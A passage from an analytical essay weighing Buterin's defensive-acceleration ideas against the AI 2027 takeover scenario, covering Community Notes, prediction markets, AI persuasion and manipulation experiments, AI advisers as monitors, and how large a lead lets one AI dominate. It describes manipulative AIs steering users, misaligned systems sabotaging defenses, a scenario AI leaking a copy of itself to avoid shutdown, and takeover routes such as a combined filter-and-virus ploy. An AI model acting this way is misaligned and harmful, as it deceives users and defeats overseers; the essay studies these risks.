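An ordinary vote would pick the partisan note. The formula attributes most of that note's popularity to its viewpoint. It gives 0.4 + 0.1 + (−1 × −0.4) = 0.9 for camp A and 0.4 + 0.1 + (1 × −0.4) = 0.1 for camp B. Viewpoint can't explain the bridging note's success, so the program gives that note a high intercept and X displays it. The real program also penalizes large intercepts more heavily than large viewpoint factors, which makes it even harder for a partisan note to pass.

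A high intercept means that people who usually disagree with each other found the note helpful. The note can still be false, because both camps can share a mistake. A true note that one camp hates will also stay hidden. Published notes seem to be accurate on at least one well-studied subject, COVID-19 vaccines. Allen and colleagues checked about 200 of these notes in a 2024 paper in the medical journal JAMA and judged about 97 percent of them accurate. Notes on politics might be less accurate, since there is often no comparable research to settle the matter.

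An attacker could try to fake the agreement, and in the example 200 fake accounts would be enough. If they had rated earlier notes the way camp B does, the program would place them in camp B. Their approval of the partisan note would then raise camp B's approval from 10 to 70 percent and the note's intercept to 0.4. X asks contributors to verify a phone number, which makes fake accounts more expensive. But the tedious part of the attack is imitating camp B for months, which AI can do cheaply.

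### Why most notes never appear

The notes need ratings from people with sufficiently diverse views, which makes them credible but also slow and scarce. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) points out that most of a false post's spread may be over before a note gets those ratings.

*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) measured the delay for about 30,000 notes on health posts. The median time from a misleading post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and reaching a verdict took another 7.2 hours. About 88 percent of the notes never collected enough ratings to get a verdict.

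Coverage is similarly low across other subjects. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) follows 437,396 notes written between November 2022 and July 2024. Only 10 percent ever appeared on a post, and 30 percent of those later disappeared as more ratings came in, so about 7 percent of all the notes written appeared and stayed up.

More notes would not help much without more raters. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), the number of notes submitted rose 59 percent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but ratings per note fell 35 percent, so the total number of ratings rose only about 3 percent. X began letting AI programs write notes in 2025, which may account for some of the increase in notes. As with software flaws, AI has made the first step easier, in this case writing notes, but people still have to do the slower work of rating them.

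*Beyond the Crowd* proposes using language models to speed up both writing and evaluating notes. Help with writing seems fairly safe, since people still have to approve the result. Automating the evaluation is riskier. A note is credible because people from opposing camps approved it, and a model's prediction that they would approve it gives less reason to trust it, especially if someone else controls the model.

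Reusing old notes might be a better way to save time, because false claims tend to recur. *Community Notes Across Platforms* matches notes on X to posts making the same claim on Bluesky, another social network, over two weeks. Some of these posts appeared when a helpful note already existed, so a shared system could have corrected them without waiting for a new vote. Buterin wants a similar system built into browsers and covering the whole internet.

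He also welcomes the breakup of the internet into smaller communities, because it is harder to persuade everyone at once when they don't all read the same thing. This conflicts somewhat with his support for Community Notes, which works only if opposing camps rate the same notes. They can't do that if each has moved to its own network.

### Betting on the truth

A prediction market sells contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 70 cents means traders treat the event as roughly 70 percent likely. Anyone with a more accurate estimate can make money by buying or selling until the price matches it. Unlike Community Notes, which rewards agreement between camps, a market rewards a lone dissenter who turns out to be correct.

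Buterin values prediction markets most while events are still unfolding. During the struggle over Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023, he found the market price a useful summary of what each new revelation meant. He accepts that these markets are often flawed but thinks confident commentators on social media are often worse.

Election markets have a good record of predicting results. Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008) compared the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls from five American presidential elections, and the market was closer to the final result 74 percent of the time. The comparison slightly favors the market, because a poll measures opinion on the day it is taken and is not a forecast.

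Manipulation is a more serious problem in prediction markets that attract few traders. In a 2025 field experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi placed random bets in 817 markets to see whether prices would recover. The effect on prices faded over time but was still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more money and an outside source of probability estimates were harder to move. A market on a rumor about a local water supply would lack all three of these protections, which markets on presidential elections have.

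Buterin also regards low trading volume as a major practical flaw of prediction markets, and suggests letting AI systems trade. This would make it easier to get a price on an obscure question. But if most traders were copies of a few models, the price would mostly reflect those models' estimates, and the copies would have no reason to bet against a mistake they shared.

Markets are also bad at forecasting human extinction, the disaster that matters most here. Someone who correctly bets that AI will kill everyone by 2030 can never collect the winnings, so the price would stay low even if traders thought extinction was likely. Markets could still forecast earlier events that people would survive, such as an outside auditor finding that a particular model has deceived its developers.

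Both of these tools deal with public claims. A chatbot can try to persuade someone in a private conversation, where there is no crowd to add notes to its claims and no market for betting on them.

### Debaters and canvassers against AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on how persuasive such conversations are. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with a human or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

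The human persuaders were skilled and motivated. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose their issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Other persuaders had advanced through a four-round persuasion tournament, and the canvassers came from a professional fundraising firm.

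| Human persuaders | Points they shifted opinion, relative to the control group | Further points AI shifted it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching produced no statistically significant improvement, and AI stayed about 4 points ahead.

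A final experiment tested behavior by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group's, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

AI seems to win by volume, writing 294 words per reply almost instantly while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims. People could hardly tell true claims from false ones, since the share of false claims they had heard was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

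These results are worrying, but they show only limited influence. In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Participants were also paid to sit through the conversation, which most voters are not. However, someone who talks to the same chatbot every day is exposed to its persuasion again long before the earlier effect has faded.

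The experiments also suggest a simple defense. A messaging service could limit how fast automated accounts write and how long their messages are, which would remove most of AI's advantage over expert humans. This would only reduce the problem, because AI would still be as persuasive as a coached debating champion and could talk to millions of people at once.

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a short exchange. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 99 percent of them true. But the developers of a persuasive AI decide whether it argues for the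 truth, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that other experiments have used AI to talk people into conspiracy theories.

### An adviser on the user's side

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin accepts that an unaided person would lose an argument with a superintelligence. He wants everyone to have a loyal personal AI, which he thinks would change the contest by acting as a "slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer" on their side. His early example is Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone for suspicious links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumors.

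Simple warnings are probably not enough. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. An adviser can do more, because it can follow the whole conversation and comment on what the other AI is doing.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI adviser could protect people from a manipulative AI. Each of 120 participants discussed four decisions with an AI: whom to hire, which fund to invest in, which strategy to present to a board, and how much access to give a coding assistant. In two of the four, the AI secretly tried to steer them to a bad choice. Half the participants also had a second AI that read the conversation and sent them private advice. The manipulative AI succeeded 65 percent of the time against people without an adviser and 30 percent against people with one.

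The adviser was a weaker model than the manipulator, which is encouraging for Buterin. The researchers also ran thousands of simulated conversations in which other AI models played the decision-maker. The manipulator succeeded in 34.7 percent of them with no adviser, 13.5 percent with a weak adviser and 10.8 percent with an adviser as capable as the manipulator. The simulations did not predict real people's choices well, so these figures are more useful for comparing advisers than for estimating how well they would work in practice.

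Advisers also raise false alarms. When the first AI was honest, people with an adviser made the right choice 8.6 percentage points less often. If 1 conversation in 100 were manipulative, an adviser would prevent about 35 bad decisions and cause about 850 over 10,000 conversations. It would prevent as many as it caused only if about one conversation in five were manipulative.

This calculation understates the adviser's value because it counts every decision equally. Many people who refused the honest coding assistant's request offered it a narrower form of access, which is not a serious loss. Preventing one person from handing over control of a laboratory could also outweigh many slightly worse investments. Still, the calculation suggests that people should use these advisers for important decisions and not for minor ones, such as choosing a restaurant.

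How the adviser warns people also matters. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a cartoon dog that barked when an AI used flattery, favored a brand or tried another trick. The study compared four versions with a control group, with 30 people in each group. The only version with a statistically significant effect showed a warning at the moment of the trick and let the user dismiss it. This reduced the share of steered choices that people accepted from 72 to 54 percent. Lessons beforehand did not clearly help, nor did requiring a written response to each warning.

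Even so, four in five participants never flagged a manipulative message. Flattery was the most effective tactic. People who were flattered accepted the recommendation 77 percent of the time and flagged the flattery only 4 percent of the time. The warning seems to have changed what people chose without making them better at spotting the next attempt, so they would still depend on warnings.

The most impressive result comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), in which 488 people asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. The AI moved the beliefs of unprotected people 15.3 points toward its aim, but moved those of people who saw explanations of its tactics as it used them only 3.3 points. An important limitation is that the explanations came from the AI's own plan, which no real manipulator would share.

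The researchers had first tried to detect the tactics with a separate AI, but its labels barely agreed with those of two team members. Those two had agreed only moderately with each other about which of 100 replies were manipulative and how. Buterin's problem of identifying the attacker also arises within a single conversation.

It may also explain why the adviser in Wachowiak and colleagues' study did comparatively well. Three of the four decisions had fairly clear facts to check, such as a fund's fees and likely returns. The hiring decision depended more on judgment. In that case, the adviser often mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths for steering, and its benefit was smaller and not statistically significant. Advisers may be more reliable when they check whether a recommendation fits the facts than when they try to infer the other AI's intent.

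None of these experiments involved a manipulator trying to defeat the adviser. A real manipulator could test arguments on popular advisers until it found some they failed to catch. It might even persuade the adviser, since AI models can be persuaded too. In the simulated conversations, models without help made the manipulator's preferred choice about a third of the time.

### Why was there no such adviser already?

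In reply to Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced delusions. He had not read Buterin's essay at the time, and was addressing anyone who expects gradual progress in AI to keep defensive AI ahead of destructive AI. His question is most damaging to that expectation when applied to tools for judging information.

The technology was at least partly available. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had already shown that an AI could reduce entrenched belief in conspiracy theories, though arguments that work on those beliefs might be useless or harmful for someone with psychosis. But nobody had turned the finding into a product that reached people in trouble. The tests of advisers described above all came in 2026, after the harm was well known.

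It is also hard to see who would have installed such an adviser. Someone who believes a chatbot has revealed a great truth does not want a second program to dispute it, and may see that program as the attacker. A family member might want to install one, but an adviser that answers to someone other than the user is no longer the loyal personal AI that Buterin has in mind.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe one correction, in which OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after the chatbot began to endorse users' harmful or delusional statements too readily. That worked because OpenAI wanted to fix the problem and still controlled the model. Neither would be true of a misaligned system that had escaped its developers. Yudkowsky's example is therefore good evidence that people will not have defensive advisers in time unless someone pays to build and distribute them before there is much demand,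 though it does not prove that such advisers are impossible.

### Protecting a few people first

Buterin concedes that getting everyone to use such tools would be very difficult on the schedule of *AI 2027*. But if the important decisions all happen within one election cycle, he suggests, it may be enough to protect the people who directly make them: politicians, civil servants, and programmers and others at certain companies. In his experience, many of them are already comfortable consulting several AIs.

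This is a sensible place to start. A few thousand people could have good advisers long before a few billion could, and their decisions are important enough to justify the false alarms. They may also be slightly harder to persuade, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue. But a persuader would concentrate on the same people. The proposal is also in some tension with d/acc's democratic aims, because for a while the public would have to trust officials who were better protected than it was.

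Kokotajlo asked where the slightly weaker analyzer would come from, since he expects OpenBrain to have no trustworthy rival of similar strength. The fictional Chinese company DeepCent might have a capable enough AI, but the company raced just as hard and its AI is misaligned too. American leaders would not trust an analyzer from DeepCent, and Kokotajlo thinks they would be right.

Consulting several AIs would not solve this problem if they all came from the same few companies, or if a misaligned system had sabotaged them while helping to build them. Advisers that share a flaw could all give the same wrong answer, and their agreement would make a politician more confident in it.

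Kokotajlo's objection is strong if the analyzer has to be nearly equal to the persuader. The simulations suggest that today it doesn't, since the weakest advisers did almost as well as the strongest. An official might therefore do better with an older model that outsiders have examined for years than with a newer one that nobody understands. Officials could also insist on short written recommendations and take time to check each claim, which would remove the speed and volume that made AI persuasive in the experiments. These precautions should work against the systems that researchers have tested. But a superintelligence might need only one short recommendation supported by carefully chosen true facts, and an older model might approve it after checking every fact.

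## How far ahead must one AI system be to overwhelm every defense?

An adviser that approves a superintelligence's carefully worded recommendation fails because it is too far behind the system it is checking. Filters and patches have a similar limit. They can cope with an attacker somewhat more capable than the defenders, but presumably not with one a thousand times more capable. The value of d/acc depends on where between those two levels the filters and patches stop working.

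In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder take over the world. The holder could use it to form a "singleton", a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all the world's major coordination problems. The holder could also choose not to use it, though Bostrom thought a superintelligence would be more likely to use it than a human group would.

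Bostrom expected the result to depend on the gap between the leading project and the next one. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), a summary of his chapter for an online reading group, puts that gap at a few months to a few years in some historical cases. Whether that is a large lead depends on the speed of the "takeoff", AI's rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A rival one month behind won't have started when the leader finishes a one-week takeoff, but would be nearly level with the leader in a takeoff that lasts ten years.

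Paul Christiano, who described the strategy-stealing assumption, wrote an opposing view for the same summary. He argued that new technologies normally spread, and that a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. One reader replied that the team wouldn't have to outproduce the world, because it could steal from others or gain control of the most important armies. Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate the team's assets than to let it start stealing theirs. But he agreed that a very fast jump in capability could be decisive, especially if it surprised most of the world.

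### Can gradual progress produce a decisive lead?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that gaining such an advantage does not require a sudden jump. He accepted Christiano's forecast that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but move 10 to 100 times faster, and asked how large a lead would have been decisive during the Industrial Revolution itself.

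He borrowed the rating system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. He argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest nation would have had a 400-point advantage over the entire world of thirty years earlier. Iron steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If a thirty-year lead was enough then, a lead of three years to about four months should be enough when everything happens 10 to 100 times faster. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage in such a future at 30 percent or more.

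A project could build this lead by keeping its discoveries secret while using everything others publish, so it would not have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo also doubted that spying would speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb, but still needed four more years to make its own.

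He later found a serious mistake in this argument and withdrew it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If the leader has 300 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals gain 100 ideas a year, they are three years behind. If AI raises their pace to 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas put them less than four months behind.

Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, as published research helps every project, the first car's lead still grows slightly in distance but shrinks sharply in time.

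He still believed that a lead of a few months to three years would be decisive in a fast enough takeoff, and that such leads are reasonably common. But he no longer believed that a project could easily keep one, unless it was a company doing a large share of the important research itself. He thought 30 percent of that research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough.

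### Turning months into a ratio

If capability doubles every *d* months and the leader is *L* months ahead, then the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable as its rival.

| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 64 |

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin used a doubling time of seven months for the length of the tasks that AI can complete on its own. By May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the doubling time at about four months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The last column is hypothetical and shows what might happen if AI did most of the work of improving AI.

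The leader's advantage in capability depends only on the ratio of its lead, *L*, to the doubling time, *d*. Suppose the doubling time falls from four months to one. If the lead also shrinks to a quarter, from six months to six weeks, as it roughly would in Kokotajlo's wind analogy, the leader remains 2.8 times as capable. If the leader's progress comes mostly from its own secret work, the lead may stay at six months, and the leader becomes 64 times as capable. So anyone worried about a decisive lead should watch how much the leading company publishes and how much others can copy, as well as how far ahead it is today.

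These numbers can't be compared directly with Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio, which compares the cost of armed forces, because the ratio in the table compares the length of tasks. A defense with an advantage of 3 therefore can't be assumed to hold off an attacker with a 2.8-fold lead in task length. An AI that can complete 16-hour tasks isn't twice as powerful as one that can complete 8-hour tasks. If breaking into a power grid takes an expert 12 hours, only the first system may be able to do it. If it takes two hours, both probably can, and if it takes 500, probably neither can.

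Power also depends on what each system controls. A company with more computers can run more copies of a weaker model. A system that already manages factories and has a government's trust can do things that a cleverer system on a rented server can't. The essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* lists further reasons why intelligence may not quickly turn into military strength. A new weapon may need a lot of electricity and many slow experiments, may be hard to fit into existing forces, or may fail the first time someone uses it.

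The table is still useful for comparing leads because it shows why a six-month lead could be harmless in one year and fatal a few years later, though it can't show which ratio is fatal.

### Three months or six?

In his 2025 exchange with Buterin, Kokotajlo said a six-month lead was probably too big. He feared that a system six months ahead of the AI systems defending people would think of a strategy they had missed or find a way to sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier even while AI was rapidly improving itself.

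At today's pace, the leader would be 1.7 times as capable in one case and 2.8 times in the other, so it is hard to see why the difference should matter so much. If capability doubled every month, the leader would be 8 times as capable in the first case and 64 times in the second, and his concern, which is about the fastest part of the takeoff, would make more sense.

He also wanted at least one of those companies to have a trustworthy AI, but he expected the extra work of making it trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months. By his estimate, that delay would probably put a careful company outside the window, unless its rivals were equally careful or somebody made them wait.

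Tom Davidson replied that six months seemed fine, because building large-scale physical infrastructure and taking over the world would take years. His argument implies that the formula should use the doubling time of physical infrastructure rather than that of software. If factories and robots double once a year, a six-month lead in building them gives the leader only 1.4 times as many. He concluded that people should be much happier about a world in which just one company solves alignment, and that this is a reason not to merge all the companies into a single project.

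He seems right about a takeover that depends on an army of robots. But hacking and persuasion need no new factories, and a pathogen may need only one laboratory. Defenders usually have much more to build. Installing the lamps for one city could take more than a year, even if a superintelligence designed them overnight.

Suppose an attack takes *A* months to prepare once an AI is capable enough, a defense takes *D* months, and the defenders' AI reaches the same level *L* months after the attacker's. The defense is ready in time only if *L* + *D* is less than *A*. If the defense takes 18 months and the attacker has a six-month lead, the attack must take more than 24 months to prepare for the defense to be ready in time.

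| Time needed to prepare the attack | Is the defense ready with no lead? | Is it ready with a six-month lead? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | No | No |
| 21 months | Yes | No |
| 36 months | Yes | Yes |

The six-month lead changes the result only if the attack takes between 18 and 24 months to prepare. If the attack takes less time, the defenders lose even with an equally good AI, unless they started building before they had it. If it takes more, they can start six months late and still be ready. Kokotajlo and Davidson were therefore disagreeing more about the attack than about the lead. The calculation somewhat overstates the defenders' chances, because it leaves out sabotage and ignores the attacker's continued improvement during preparation. But it suggests that supporters of d/acc can gain more by starting the slow work early than by worrying about the exact size of the lead.

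### Surviving the first blow

Buterin argued mainly against a sudden and complete victory. Kokotajlo agreed that localized, hard-to-hack defenses could prevent one, but he did not think they would stop Consensus-1, the AI that ends up in control in *AI 2027*, from winning the war that followed. Even if France's power grid resisted superintelligent hackers, France would still have to defeat a huge force of robots and drones produced by the world's two largest economies, both growing explosively.

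Defenses that keep a first strike from being decisive give people time, but that time helps whichever side is growing faster. Suppose two sides are equally strong after a failed first strike, but the attacker's industry doubles every six months and the defender's every year. After two years, the attacker's industry has grown 16-fold and the defender's fourfold, so the attacker is four times as strong.

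Lukas Finnveden, another participant, pointed out that Buterin's first precondition was meant to address this. If different authorities control the police and the armed forces, and different companies supply their AI, there may be no single robot army for Consensus-1 to command. Finnveden doubted that local police forces could compete with a national military, but he thought the military might well use several suppliers. (Whether systems from different suppliers would stay loyal or join forces is a separate problem.) Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could build its forces this way. He didn't think it would, because this would slow it down in competition with China, its leaders would already have decided that their AI was safe, and the AI would by then be very good at lobbying them.

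The early nuclear age is the closest historical case. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and it did not take over the world. In the comments on Grace's summary, one reader suggested that it could have done so by striking Soviet cities and quickly replacing the bombs it had used. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had lost much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942 and recovered, so losing a few more cities might not have defeated it.

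Restraint also played a part. Some senior American officers favored a preventive war, but according to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, President Eisenhower balked at the expected number of deaths. A misaligned system can't be relied on to have similar scruples. The first reason for doubt still applies, however. A large country can absorb a terrible blow, and even a four-year lead in the most destructive weapon ever built may not have been decisive. If technological progress were 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent of a four-year lead would be about two weeks to five months.

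After the Soviet Union acquired its own bombs and the means to deliver them, each side's ability to retaliate discouraged the other from attacking. The essay argues that a decisive advantage has to overcome this deterrent, for instance by killing the leaders who would give the order, destroying their weapons, or sheltering the attacker's own population. A misaligned AI has no population to shelter, but it needs data centers and electricity, which people could threaten, so it would probably first try to gain control of whatever could destroy them. Keeping some of those means out of any AI's reach would make a quick, decisive victory harder. It would help much less in a long war against an AI that could build new data centers elsewhere.

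### Has anyone written the scenario?

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a page on defensive technologies and other preparations that people could begin now, a page on the point where events depart from *AI 2027*, and one to three pages on what happens next, ending around 2035. Buterin had to explain either how the misaligned systems in America and China fail to take over despite having convinced political and corporate leaders to trust them, or why they fail to win that trust.

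One reader accepted the challenge in *Shanzson AI 2027 Timeline*, which follows the original race until early 2028 and then adds killings by household robots and a man-made pandemic. These frighten governments into regulating advanced AI so heavily that they almost ban it. A commenter found the story implausible from early 2028 onward, arguing that a misaligned AI would have no reason to murder people in their homes and get itself shut down, and would instead behave well until it expected to win. The story also doesn't really test d/acc, since an early warning followed by a near-ban saves people.

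Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* announces a more substantial attempt, a d/acc scenario running to 2035 that Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote with contributions from Buterin and others. They also wrote a second scenario about AI as a controllable tool. The d/acc scenario's defenses include local electricity networks that earn money in normal times and disconnect from the main grid during a failure. These would help with one weakness of lamps and sensors, though one reader objected that storing several days of electricity in batteries is still prohibitively expensive. The Foresight Institute presents both futures as alternatives to stories about short timelines and centralized control, and says they are plausible under specific conditions. Kokotajlo asked what happens when those conditions don't hold.

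A third scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), whose author worked with Kokotajlo's team, changes the size of the lead. Three American companies begin only a month apart, closer than Kokotajlo had asked for, and the leading Chinese company is more than six months behind. The best American AI, Agent-4, learns that its makers may shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy. The American government then orders the original shut down, and by early November 2027 China is in front.

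The story is more about competing AI systems than about protecting a population, so it doesn't meet the challenge either. But it exposes a weakness in any rule that measures a lead in months. A six-month lead can disappear overnight if somebody steals the model, and a defender may then suddenly face a very different opponent. A government can also give up its lead by acting responsibly.

Kokotajlo has since written a hopeful scenario of his own. As Lawfare describes it, *AI 2040* is a policy roadmap in which the United States and China delay superintelligence and make their AI research highly transparent to each other. The plan's first principle, according to an interview with him published by Rodriguez and Cox, is to buy time. He may have shown how people could avoid the contest, but he hasn't shown how they could win it with better defenses. These attempts therefore leave his challenge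 to Buterin unmet. Supporters still lack a scenario with dates for the case that matters most, but this doesn't prove that the strategy would fail, because writing a convincing scenario is hard and few people have tried.

### How large are the leads?

The leads among top AI models have been small. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a new flagship model between November 18 and December 11, 2025. The scenario about competing AIs starts from the observation that several companies were competing for the lead at the beginning of 2026. This is close to the situation Kokotajlo hoped for, at least among released models.

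The gap between countries is larger. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. If capability doubles every four months, the average gap makes the American leader 3.4 times as capable, and the range runs from 2 to about 11 times. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models anyone can download were about three months behind the best models of any kind. That lag is particularly important to d/acc because people can run downloadable models on their own machines without depending on a company, though a terrorist can also run them without anyone watching.

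These are averages over a period when the companies mostly released their best work, so they are a poor guide to the models that a company keeps to itself. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and a company could keep a more worrying model secret. Suppose the leader uses each new model internally for four months before releasing it, and its nearest rival waits only one. If the rival's public models seem two months behind, the rival is actually five months behind.

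In 2019, Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in a takeoff, using public research while keeping their own secret. If he was right, public figures on the companies' leads will be least reliable when those leads are most dangerous. Governments could correct for this by requiring companies to report what their internal models can do, including how much the models speed up the companies' own research.

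That last number would show whether the table's hypothetical column is becoming reality. If AI speeds up AI research only modestly, the doubling time may stay near four months, and today's leads will remain twofold or threefold. If each improvement makes the next one come faster, those leads will widen, as Buterin explained in his 80,000 Hours interview.

There is some reason to think that the leader's progress still helps its followers. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo now thinks Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. He concludes that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. If he is right, followers can easily stay fairly close to the leader but will struggle to overtake it. That helps d/acc as long as the leader continues to publish, sell or lose its secrets.

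### Attacks that nobody foresaw

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would regard most of this arithmetic as irrelevant. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that people can be confident of losing to a superintelligence without knowing how they would lose. Someone playing the best chess program can predict that it will win but not which moves it will make, because anyone who could predict its moves would play equally well.

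Abram Demski objected to Buterin's whole approach for the same reason. Buterin goes through the weapons in *AI 2027* and shows that each might fail. Demski replied that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any that people can describe, so it is not very reassuring that the described ones might fail.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare people to the Aztecs, who could not have known what Spanish guns would do. Readers of Grace's summary had argued over the same example years earlier. One noted that a few hundred Spaniards had conquered an empire of millions, in both Mexico and Peru. Others pointed out that European diseases did much of the damage and that many local rebels joined the invaders. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would also find local allies, perhaps by advising one side in a war between humans.

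His argument from unforeseen means is persuasive once the gap is huge, but it doesn't establish how large the gap has to be, or that it will become that large. The Spaniards hadn't planned to use disease as a weapon, and it killed people who had no immunity and no idea how infection works. An opponent that is six months ahead of the second-best AI is in a very different position. The chess program beats people because it is enormously better than they are and both sides start with equal pieces, whereas humans would start with nearly all of the world's factories, weapons and power stations.

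*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* gives two reasons to expect the first decisive weapon to be something people have already imagined. An early superintelligence would probably reach the easier technologies first, and those are mostly the ones experts already expect within 20 to 50 years. An attacker with rivals close behind would also have a reason to use the first method that works, since the rivals might catch up while it waited for a better one. The essay cites H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one.

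Wells's readers, however, could not have done much with his warning. He had the source of the energy right but the mechanism wrong, and people who foresee a weapon don't necessarily have a defense against it. An attack can also be surprising without using surprising technology. Viliam, a reader of Kokotajlo's post, suggested that an AI could first make it embarrassing to own protective equipment, then sell filters that stop every virus except the one it plans to release, and keep a list of the people who bought something better. Each part of this plan is familiar, but a defender who had prepared for each part separately might still miss the danger of combining them.

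The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more basic objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, meaning the ability to change the world. Some tasks also involve too much randomness for greater intelligence to improve performance beyond a certain point. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

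If they are right about forecasting, long secret plans are fragile. A plan with ten steps that each work 90 percent of the time succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. A clever planner can adapt when a step fails, which raises the odds of success, but each failure also gives somebody a chance to notice the plan.

Their prediction about persuasion already looks less likely to be right. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI raised donations about three times as much as professional canvassers did. Giving away part of a £1 bonus goes only slightly against a person's interests, so the result doesn't refute the prediction. But it suggests that any ceiling on persuasion is higher than trained people have reached.

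Buterin can accept that superhuman skill is extremely powerful because he thinks defenders will have it too. In *My response to AI 2027* he argues that people can influence whether the leading AI becomes powerful enough to easily eliminate them and every other AI. He also argues that a civilization that had cured aging could probably make a wearable device that detects an infection and immediately prints and injects a treatment, even for a pathogen nobody had thought of. Some defenses against unforeseen attacks are already possible in software. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post arguing that cybersecurity probably favors defense, gives the example of TeX, a typesetting program that is nearly free of bugs. Its creator stopped adding features in 1990 and has only corrected errors since.

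As in the example of the hundred flaws, defenders could use their own AI to look for new kinds of attack. A programmer can fix a software flaw in an afternoon, but defending against a new kind of biological attack may require equipment in every building. Finding such an attack first helps only if defenders find it early enough to build that equipment.

Kokotajlo replied that someone has to make the wearable device, and that if the only superintelligences are misaligned, they would sabotage it like any other defense that threatened their plans.

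Relying on d/acc against such an opponent means assuming that the gap stays small while AI improves fastest, that at least one system near the front works for people, and that the slow physical defenses exist before the attack is ready. For a long war, it also means assuming that the defenders' industry can keep up. Concluding that defenses are useless means assuming that some system gets far ahead or gains control of its rivals, stays hidden or trusted while it prepares, and can get around material shortages, slow experiments and bad luck. Yudkowsky and Soares think a large enough gap makes the second set of assumptions almost certain, and they may be right. But a company three months ahead at today's pace doesn't have such a gap, and the evidence on how quickly it could gain one is still poor.

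## Would many powerful AI systems keep one another in check?

A small lead protects people only if the systems just behind would use their strength against the leader. People who oppose a single world AI project often count on this. They want many companies and countries to develop powerful AI, so that none can dominate the rest. Buterin called this "polytheistic AI" in his 2023 essay and worried that it would be unstable.

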